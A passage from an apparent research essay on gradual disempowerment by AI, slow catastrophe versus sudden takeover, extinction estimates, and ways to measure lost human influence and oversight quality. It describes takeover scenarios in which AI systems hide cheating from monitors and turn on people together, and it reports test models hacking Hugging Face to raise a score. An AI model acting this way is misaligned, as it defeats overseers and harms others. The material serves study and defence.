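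Solar panels on the ground would largely avoid this problem, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. But if they turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would have to cover about 30 million square kilometres even with no gaps between them, roughly twice the area of the world's cropland. Factories and computers could keep running in a hotter world with fewer farms, but many people could not live in it.

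Oxygen is much less likely to be depleted. At present rates, burning fuel would take tens of thousands of years to use up the oxygen in the air, and the fuel would run out long before that.

None of this is a forecast. The 18 per cent comes from numbers that Korinek and Suh chose to illustrate a model, and energy use might grow much more slowly than output, as it does in rich countries. Equipment shortages are already slowing the growth of data centres. Governments would also have to allow the damage. They decide what people may build on farmland and have decades of practice at protecting land and water, with mixed success. If Christiano is right, firms run by aligned AI would secure food and oxygen for their owners.

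Machines could use up what people need only if people had already lost the power to stop them, through the economic and political changes that earlier sections describe. Depletion could make that loss permanent and deadly, but it is unlikely to be where the trouble starts. Most people would face shortages before the land or water ran out. The poorest would go without as soon as other buyers could pay more, so rising prices for food, land and water would show the danger long before falling oxygen levels did.

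## How slow catastrophe differs from a sudden AI takeover

In a slow catastrophe, people who see food and land prices rise for ten years have time to find out why and respond. In a sudden takeover, they might have only days, and they might notice nothing until AI systems already controlled the computers, power stations and weapons needed to stop them. The two also differ in who causes them and what would prevent them.

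| | Sudden takeover | Slow catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One AI system, or many acting together | Firms, governments and consumers, each using AI for their own ends |
| Whether any AI intends harm | AI systems knowingly override people, though perhaps without hostility | Not necessarily, since every system may do what its operator asks |
| Speed | Days to months, perhaps after a long period of concealment | Years to decades |
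| Warning signs | Cheating, deception and escapes during tests, unless the systems hide them | Falling wages, unaccountable agencies and rising prices, all of which can have other causes |
| When recovery ends | When AI systems can defeat any attempt to stop them | At no obvious moment, but once people have no practical way to reverse the loss |
| Whether intent alignment would prevent it | Yes, if every powerful system has it and nobody orders a takeover | Not by itself |

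The last row matters most for policy. An intent-aligned AI system will not seize power for itself, but it may still recommend dropping human oversight, as the adviser in the two-firm game does.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event. Her example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system isn't hostile to people, but it endangers them because they might switch it off and because it could turn their factories and bodies into paperclips. Each resource it acquires also helps it acquire more.

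Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Every year, AI-related disruption lowers that limit by 12 and repairs raise it by 10. A cyberattack of 60 units does no lasting damage in the first year, but after 21 years the limit has fallen to 58 and the same attack exceeds it. Investigators might blame the attackers, although two more units of repair a year would have kept the limit at 100.

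Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through connections, grows through feedback and tips a whole system into a different state. In the decisive case, one AI system reaches almost everything and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, different AI systems damage different parts of the economy, politics and the military. The damage spreads between them and gradually reduces society's ability to correct itself. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance.

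Her example scenario is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made it nearly impossible to hold a rational public debate. Criminals have hijacked household devices and use them to attack power grids. People know that governments are watching them and censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. The collapse then happens in five steps:

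1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash, and people riot.
3. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order.
4. AI systems make more mistakes in the chaotic conditions, and hospitals and communication networks start to fail.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

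The scenario usefully illustrates how harms that experts study separately could make each other worse. It is less useful for showing that the slow build-up is what matters. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the attack in the scenario, which leaves billions of people without electricity, would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

The accumulative hypothesis also differs from gradual disempowerment, although both are slow. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a crash that everyone would notice, whereas under gradual disempowerment people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without a crash.

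### What would make the loss permanent

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. International connections also helped the recovery from COVID-19. Scientists had working vaccines within a year, and by 2021 the world economy was larger than before the pandemic.

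In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They say that anyone who predicts extinction must explain what would kill people in remote places who hardly depend on modern infrastructure, and that anyone who predicts irreversible collapse must explain why the survivors could never rebuild enough for a viable future, even one with quite different institutions. Showing that the survivors would still be struggling after 50 or 100 years is not enough.

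By this standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario shows severe harm but not irreversible collapse, because nothing in its five steps permanently deprives survivors of the knowledge, materials or population they would need to rebuild. Her description of 2040 includes laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Those pathogens might make recovery impossible, but the laboratories play no part in the collapse.

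Sienicki and Sienicki also show how to separate these claims when estimating risk. Let *p* be the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if the catastrophe happens. The chance of both a catastrophe and a permanent loss is then *p*(1 − *Q*). If *p* were 20 per cent and *Q* were 95 per cent, this chance would be 1 per cent. The total risk of permanent loss also includes the chance of such a loss without a catastrophe. If there were a 5 per cent chance that people permanently lost their influence in this way, the total would be 6 per cent, and someone who counted only catastrophes would miss five-sixths of it.

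It is easier to see how disempowerment could become permanent than how a blackout could. After a blackout, engineers still know how to restore the power, and people want them to. People who have lost their influence would need that same influence to get it back. But handing decisions to AI does not prove that the loss is permanent, because people often delegate decisions and later change their minds.

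An agency might have the legal right to switch off an AI system, and someone standing next to the switch, but be unable to do it in practice because it has no other way to run the service. Sienicki and Sienicki think backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures for taking over would make switching it off less disruptive.

### How long a slow decline could last

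Christiano's 2019 essay on proxies is one of the best-known accounts of slow catastrophe, but he expected a takeover to follow. In the comments, Carl Shulman complained that readers would wrongly conclude that no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that machines would take control after the slow phase, perhaps about a year later. He had concentrated on the slow phase because people could still change the outcome then, and it would be far too late once robot armies were killing people.

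Shulman expected people to fix such problems quickly if they still could, and thought that people who could no longer fix them would go on to lose nearly everything. He therefore doubted that a world only partly under human control could last. He could imagine one lasting mix, in which AI systems took over some countries, such as the United States and China, while others, such as Japan, kept their AI systems under human control.

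In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that the slow phase would be short, with one to five years between AI that doubles what people can produce and AI that makes human labour obsolete. His reason was that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was halving roughly every year. This made little difference while AI did little of the world's work, but once AI systems could replace researchers and workers, halving their cost would be rather like doubling the workforce.

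In the same interview, Christiano suggested that the form of the catastrophe would depend on how people reacted. He expected them mostly not to resist, and to understand less and less of what was happening. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but nothing ever gets done and nobody can explain why. If people did try to switch the machines off, there might be a violent conflict instead. The same misaligned systems could therefore cause a slow decline or a sudden takeover, depending on whether people fought back.

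A slow handover could also give AI systems the means to take over. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world in which AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most computer code and would fight any war. Few people understand this work in detail, so developers train the systems by rewarding good results, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. A system penalized for cheating may learn to stop, or to cheat only where nobody will notice. If many systems learned to hide their cheating, they might all turn against people at once, including the ones meant to monitor the others.

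Asking whether AI systems do what their operators want is a better way to tell a slow catastrophe from a takeover than asking how fast it happens. If they don't, a slow decline may well be the early part of a takeover. If they do, the decline could continue for decades, and preventing it would require changing the incentives of firms and governments as well as the AI.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

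Christiano now thinks a takeover could come very soon. The first of his Toronto lectures opens by describing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Forbes Australia also reported on the lectures (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In the takeover he describes, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

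His warning is not based on a mathematical model, and he calls any number subjective. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes they will be more careful and the real figure will be much lower. In September he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

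Part of his evidence is the incident in which models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the models did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take full control. Those are large exceptions, but the incident shows AI systems breaking into other people's computers to get a better test score. He is also worried by the pace of progress and, Infobae reports, cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed under 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40 per cent.

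If Christiano is right, there may be no time for a decline that takes decades. But his September estimate left an 85 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic loss of control over the next three years, and a society that avoided a takeover would still have to deal with falling wages and governments that need their citizens less. He thinks developers should probably slow down now. That would give people more time to prevent both a takeover and a slow decline, though slow harms would also have longer to build up.

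### Whether aligned advisers would be enough

If developers solve intent alignment before any takeover happens, everyone could ask a capable and honest AI adviser whether people were losing control of the economy and what to do about it. In its profile of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason the problem might solve itself.

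A comment under a later post by Critch adds that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They are more likely to be held back by disagreement over whether the danger is real and which policies would work than by a lack of power. AI could help them reach agreement on both questions, and in a slow catastrophe they would have years to use it.

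This is a good reason to expect that people would notice a slow decline, but a weaker one to expect that they would stop it, because each adviser serves its own user. A minister may ask an adviser how to stay in office rather than how to keep the government answerable to voters. A voter's adviser could explain what the minister was doing, but the voter might have little power to prevent it.

80,000 Hours gives the example of a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The board will hesitate before overruling it again. If every board learns to defer, people lose control of the economy even though each system did as it was told.

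The same problem can arise between countries. Suppose ten countries can each grow by 4 per cent a year if they let AI run their ministries and companies, or by 2 per cent if people keep the final say. Every country's adviser correctly warns that people will lose control for good if all ten let AI take charge. But the adviser to a country considering holding out alone would also have to warn that, after 20 years, its economy would be about a third smaller than each of its rivals'.

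The countries need an agreement, and aligned AI advisers could help them negotiate one and check that everyone complies. Much therefore depends on whether AI helps rivals cooperate as much as it helps them compete.

Advisers might also miss a change in what people want. Christiano told Filan that if a society develops in a bad direction, it will probably be happy with where it ends up, and that nobody outside it can tell it to try again. An adviser that gives people what they want at the time has no obvious reason to object.

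Aligned advisers would probably prevent a decline that hurt almost everyone and benefited nobody powerful, but they would be less useful against one that enriched their most influential users. They would help most if people had them early, while workers could still strike and governments still needed taxpayers. Jedlička expects people to resist during this period.

### Critch's estimate of gradual extinction

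Critch doubts that obedient AI would be enough to save humanity. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (Critch, 2024), he estimates an 85 per cent chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He attributes most of this risk to a gradual loss of control after people have kept control of the first AGI systems.

| Route to extinction | Chance | When it would probably become inevitable | When the last people would die |
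|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of an early AGI system | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
| Gradually giving up control afterwards | A further 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

The dates of death apply to the part of each risk that falls in the period shown. On these figures, humanity would still have a 77 per cent chance of extinction even if it kept control of the first AGI systems (50 of the remaining 65 percentage points).

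Critch had become much more pessimistic since 2021, when he put the chance of gradual extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. He also seems to have corrected the post after publishing it. One of his comments quotes the post's figure for the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040 as 44 per cent, but the figure in the post is now 40 per cent. The total of 50 per cent did not change.

The gradual route resembles the production web and ends with people dying from pollution, lack of resources, war or a combination of these. Critch expects this because he thinks between 1 and 10 per cent of people will accept it, an attitude he calls "successionism". Some of them believe that humanity does not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1 per cent, perhaps as many as 10 per cent, of AI developers are willing to cause human extinction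 to achieve other goals. Intent alignment would not stop them, because their AI systems would do what they asked.

This explains why some people might want such an economy, but not how so few of them would overcome everyone else. Critch expects them to gain power as the economy changes, but he gives no model of how. His figure for AI developers is an impression from conversations, not a survey result.

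Another commenter questioned whether the gradual route adds any risk, arguing that technology powerful enough to replace the whole economy would probably kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that extinction by 2035 would most likely be sudden, but he expects the gradual kind to take until the 2040s. If people lose control of an AGI system and it then automates the economy and kills them, he counts this only in the 35 per cent.

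Others who take the danger seriously give less precise estimates. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who thinks humanity's disempowerment and extinction, whether quick or gradual, could be more likely than not. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely the gradual scenarios are. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction because nobody has yet measured the factors it would depend on.

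## Measuring the loss of human influence

Estimates of the probability of a gradual catastrophe vary widely, partly because nobody has a good measure of how much influence people still have. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, found no widely accepted metric for tracking the loss of this influence as AI takes over decisions.

### Why counting AI use is not enough

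The amount of work people delegate to AI doesn't by itself show whether they are losing influence, because delegation can either raise or lower it. A shop owner who lets AI do the accounts gains time to look for better suppliers. If AI also picks the suppliers and sets the prices, and the owner forgets how to do either, the owner has less say in the business. AI use goes up in both cases. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticises many proposed metrics for this reason and suggests interviewing the people whom the metrics describe.

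Whether people can still change the goals matters more than whether they delegate decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. Many people seem to want that arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI, found that participants often wanted an AI agent to do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say.

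Prosperity can also hide a loss of influence, because people who are getting richer have less reason to ask who is making the decisions. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "hollow economy", in which output rises quickly but a growing share of it meets measurable targets without giving people what they wanted.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers one way to measure lost influence. It defines disempowerment as how much less a person achieves with an AI adviser than they could have achieved alone, judged by the preferences they started with. Someone who could have reached 100 units alone but reaches 80 with the adviser has lost 20. Nobody can observe what that person would have achieved alone, so a researcher would need a comparison group of similar people without advisers.

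### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose different indicators for each of the three systems they study.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can sway emotions or invent ideologies |
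| Politics | How complex laws are; how much courts, policymakers and security forces use AI; how far democratic methods still change outcomes |

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes measuring human influence on culture with a single index that combines four scores: how much popular work people create, what share of distribution decisions they make, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Such an index can stay the same even when one score changes a lot. Suppose the four scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.7. If they later become 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is still 0.7, although AI now makes four-fifths of distribution decisions.

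The complexity of laws is easier to measure, since researchers can count words and cross-references. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, 2020) used such counts and found that federal statutes in the United States and Germany grew substantially between 1994 and 2018. This growth came before AI could draft a bill, so further growth would not show that AI was responsible. Researchers would also need to know who drafted each clause and whether the legislators who voted for it understood it.

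Legal complexity could also overstate or understate the loss of influence. A chatbot may help a tenant understand a long housing law that previously only lawyers could follow. A one-sentence law that gives an automated agency full discretion over benefits is easy to read but leaves citizens with hardly any influence. Public registers of government software provide only some of the missing information. The US government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in federal agencies, but it does not show how often officials depart from the software's recommendations.

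### Who decides inside firms

Several surveys come close to measuring the share of company decisions that AI makes. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, nearly 90 per cent said AI agents play some decision-making role in their organisations.

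These figures count firms rather than decisions, so a firm whose agent reorders printer paper counts the same as one whose agent closes factories. Results also depend on how the question is worded. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62 per cent of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those firms give them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. But the British survey from October 2026 found that financial firms' agents mostly supported decisions that people still made. A 2024 British survey used a better unit, individual uses of AI. It found some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of them and fully autonomous decisions in only 2 per cent, The Stack reported.

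Human influence can be measured from records of what people do, as well as from what executives say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. That is plausible, although some users interrupted for reasons that had little to do with control, such as finding the agent too slow.

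The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions from records that did not include checks made elsewhere.

AI developers may be delegating work to AI faster than anyone else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while people supervised and approved the result. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions. But Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50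 of them.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest counting the groups with enough votes to decide something. On a board of seven people that decides by majority, any four members can win a vote, and there are 35 possible groups of four. If AI systems took three of the seats, only one of those groups would be all human, though every group would still include at least one person. If AI systems took a fourth seat, they could outvote the people. Such a count would show the change before any vote went against the human members.

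AI can also gain influence without a vote by choosing which options a board sees. Boudreaux calls this "agenda control" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) and considers it the subtlest way people could lose influence, because they would never know what the AI had left out.

### What a 99 per cent approval rate can mean

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and a firm's managers approve 99 per cent of them. That approval rate could mean the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it. In the table, careful managers reject every bad recommendation, while inattentive ones reject 100 at random.

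| | Careful managers | Inattentive managers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 100 | 500 |
| Recommendations rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 100 | 5 |
| Bad recommendations approved | 0 | 495 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |

Real rejections can be nearly as uninformative as random ones. The most common reason executives in the SAS survey gave for overriding AI was that it had not explained its answer well enough. They cited this more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. An AI system's approval rate might therefore rise if it got better at explaining bad advice.

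The firm could find out by planting errors. It would mix 50 recommendations it knows are bad into the normal flow and make sure none takes effect. The careful managers would reject all 50, while the inattentive ones, who reject 1 in 100 of whatever they see, would probably approve all 50.

The result also helps estimate how many real errors get through. If managers catch 45 of the 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 90 per cent, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 78 to 97 per cent. If they also reject 90 real errors that month, there are probably about 100 in total, and about ten get through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

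Other industries already use such tests. US airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the people who review their agents' work in the same way. Outside testers have planted failures to check the companies' monitoring software, but no company has published a similar test of its human reviewers.

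Reviewers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they usually catch errors. A comment under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that testers tend to plant the kinds of errors they already expect, and that an organisation may spot a problem but respond slowly or avoid responding for fear of liability. The test also can't detect agenda control. To detect it, the firm could ask managers to write down their own options in a random sample of cases before they see the AI's. If good options regularly appear on the managers' lists but not on the AI's, the AI is narrowing their choice.

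### Influence over people's beliefs and choices

Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the advice people get about their marriages, so they have to look for signs of harm in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

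Under one definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Take someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. AI could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic growth above wildlife, or write a public comment that they submit even though it does not express their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself. For example, people who use satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars are not disempowered, because they can still get where they want to go.

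The study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | How common |
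|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In about 1 in 5,600, they had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

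Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they had acted on false beliefs. The share fell below average only when users showed signs of regret. Asking people whether AI has harmed their judgement would therefore miss some of the worst cases. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

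The exact rates should be treated with caution. The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over time. The AI ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but severe cases are so rare that even rare mistakes could distort their rate. The rate for beliefs equals about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce about 750 false cases.

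The study's measure is also narrower than influence over society. It counts a well-informed voter who acts on their own values as empowered, even if the government ignores every vote.

### Early warnings

An early-warning indicator has to change while people can still respond. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. The trend matters more than the level, because each step may be reasonable on its own. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

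Pistillo and colleagues propose timing how long people take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. A surge of alerts could make such delays much longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, though a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

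Ecologists have tested a similar idea against real events. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Michigan lake and compared it with a nearby lake. In 2011 they reported that warning signs had appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

For a government, the equivalent might be how long it takes to correct a wrong decision. The Dutch government would have scored badly in the benefits scandal, but it did eventually correct itself, so slow correction does not always mean that control is permanently lost. No society has yet permanently lost its influence to AI, so researchers cannot check which indicators would predict such a loss. They could at least test the indicators on past cases in which people lost influence for other reasons.

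### Simulated societies

Researchers can also build small societies of AI agents and observe them, as in the fishing experiments with shared resources. These simulations can show that a failure is possible and which rules prevent it. They can predict how often it would happen in reality only if they match data that their designers did not use to build them.

Some simulations of people have passed a test of this kind. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The models matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This shows that a model can predict what individuals say in a survey, but not that a thousand such models would together reproduce an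 election or a bank run, where people react to one another.

Simulating AI agents is easier in one respect, because researchers can use the same models that companies deploy, but the results are harder to check. Few real societies of agents exist, and outsiders may not know who is in them. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) reports that Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, banned human posts when it opened in January 2026, but some of its users turned out to be people pretending to be agents. Anyone checking a simulation against Moltbook posts would first have to work out which ones agents had written.

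When competing German petrol stations adopted pricing software, their margins rose, broadly in line with simulations of learning programs. Researchers could check this because fuel prices are public and only some stations adopted the software. A similar check on AI in company boardrooms or ministries would need records of what the AI recommended, what people decided and how things turned out.

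## Giving institutions and AI systems better objectives

Even if measurements showed that a market or a ministry was drifting away from what people want, somebody would still have to work out what it should aim for instead. Few researchers do this full-time. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time staff work on aligning markets, institutions and cultures, as well as individual AI systems.

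### Whether a market has an objective

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on internet security, co-founded the AI Objectives Institute to apply ideas from AI alignment to the economy. In an online discussion, he argued that markets produce some bad outcomes because they in effect maximise an objective that omits things people care about, such as the clean water in the earlier example. He wanted to study whether and how to add the missing incentives, rather than dismantle markets.

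A critic in the same discussion denied that markets have an objective. The critic argued that programmers can change what an AI system maximises, but a market is just people trading voluntarily for their own reasons. The critic attributed bad outcomes to strategic interaction, which can leave everyone worse off than necessary even when each person acts sensibly.

Economic theory gives each side some support. Under textbook conditions, with perfect competition and no externalities, a market reaches the same outcome as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with more weight on the rich. So it can make sense to treat a market as if it had an objective and pollution as a term missing from it. But in the two-firm game about human oversight, both firms drop oversight and earn 3 each when they could have earned 5 each, so the outcome doesn't maximise any sensible objective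 for the pair.

Better objectives could still solve the game if the firms themselves adopted them. A firm that gives its rival's profit more than half the weight of its own does better by keeping oversight, whatever the rival does. But if only one firm adopts this objective, it earns 1 while its rival earns 7. The critic's diagnosis therefore fits races between firms better, while Eckersley's fits harms such as pollution, which a firm can cause even without competitors.

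Eckersley admitted that attempts to add missing incentives could backfire. Taxes, regulations, product labels and investors' social targets can all fail through Goodhart's law, and he saw these failures as closely analogous to failures of AI safety. He also suspected that the left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they start from different guesses about whether markets or bureaucracies are more likely to do harm. The institute hoped to reduce both kinds of harm.

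Eckersley died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over the institute, according to IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to 'course correct' AI development* (2023). In February 2023 the institute published a whitepaper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. One of its ideas was that solutions to problems in technical systems might also work in social systems, and vice versa.

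The AI Objectives Institute planned a prototype of an "Open Agency Architecture", which would divide an institution's work among separate, verified components. Some components would be people and others AI systems, and people would oversee the connections between them. The institute first aimed for the prototype to match a single large model on small learning tasks. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from technology, recommended a $500,000 grant for two other projects (Future of Life Institute, *AI Objectives Institute*, 2023). One was Moral Mirror, a journal that uses AI to help people reflect on what they want. The other, Talk to the City, summarises public opinion and has the clearest record of practical use.

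### Serving the operator or everyone affected

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment, like intent alignment, concerns only the operator's goals. A system is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics much more polarised, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. The system is aligned with Mark's goals (direct alignment) but not with society's (social alignment).

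Mark has no reason of his own to fix the problem, whereas an employer who wanted a fair recruitment program and got a biased one would want to correct it. Korinek and Balwit therefore think that direct alignment mainly requires building systems well, while social alignment also requires governance through norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology.

Social alignment also requires a way to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Suppose Mark could choose among three designs that affect two groups of equal size. The table gives each group's welfare.

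| Design | Heavy users | Everyone else | Total | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

If option A gives the highest total welfare, option B is best for the worse-off group, and option C is worse than either for everyone, then people who care most about total welfare will choose A and people who care most about the worse-off group will choose B, but both will reject C. Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can write down a complete ranking of outcomes for a whole society, but they think a partial ranking is possible. In this example, a regulator could ban C without deciding between A and B.

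### Recording why people value things

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. The "stack" is the series of layers between one person and the wider economy. A user of a social network may want meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The information that reaches investors doesn't show whether the user found any connection.

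Edelman and colleagues blame this loss partly on how designers represent what people value. Economists and AI developers often use preferences, which rank outcomes and are usually inferred from people's choices. A ranking leaves out the reasons for a choice, so someone who scrolls for three hours out of addiction looks the same as someone who enjoys it, and a disagreement about free speech looks like a difference in taste.

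Developers also write instructions in ordinary language, such as "be helpful". These can express more, but they leave a lot open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI system told to be helpful might provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. When developers add another instruction to correct a mistake, they can't be sure how it will interact with the existing ones.

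Edelman and colleagues want to replace both with "thick models of value". A thick model limits what can count as a value and records why people hold it and how it relates to their other values. They compare this to grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. For example, a model might accept only things that are part of living well, which would include friendship but exclude getting rich, because people want money for the sake of something else. A model could also record why one value improves on another. Someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the other person, which helps explain when to be blunt and when to be gentle.

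Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that they want to be healthy. An assistant with a thick model might learn that they want energy and enjoyment from exercise. It could then reject a training plan that would improve their blood tests but make them miserable.

Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is "still mostly theoretical", but they describe one trial of a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman tested it on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed each participant about difficult cases, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible and tell her not to have the abortion. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to trusted mentors and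 connect the choice to her own faith.

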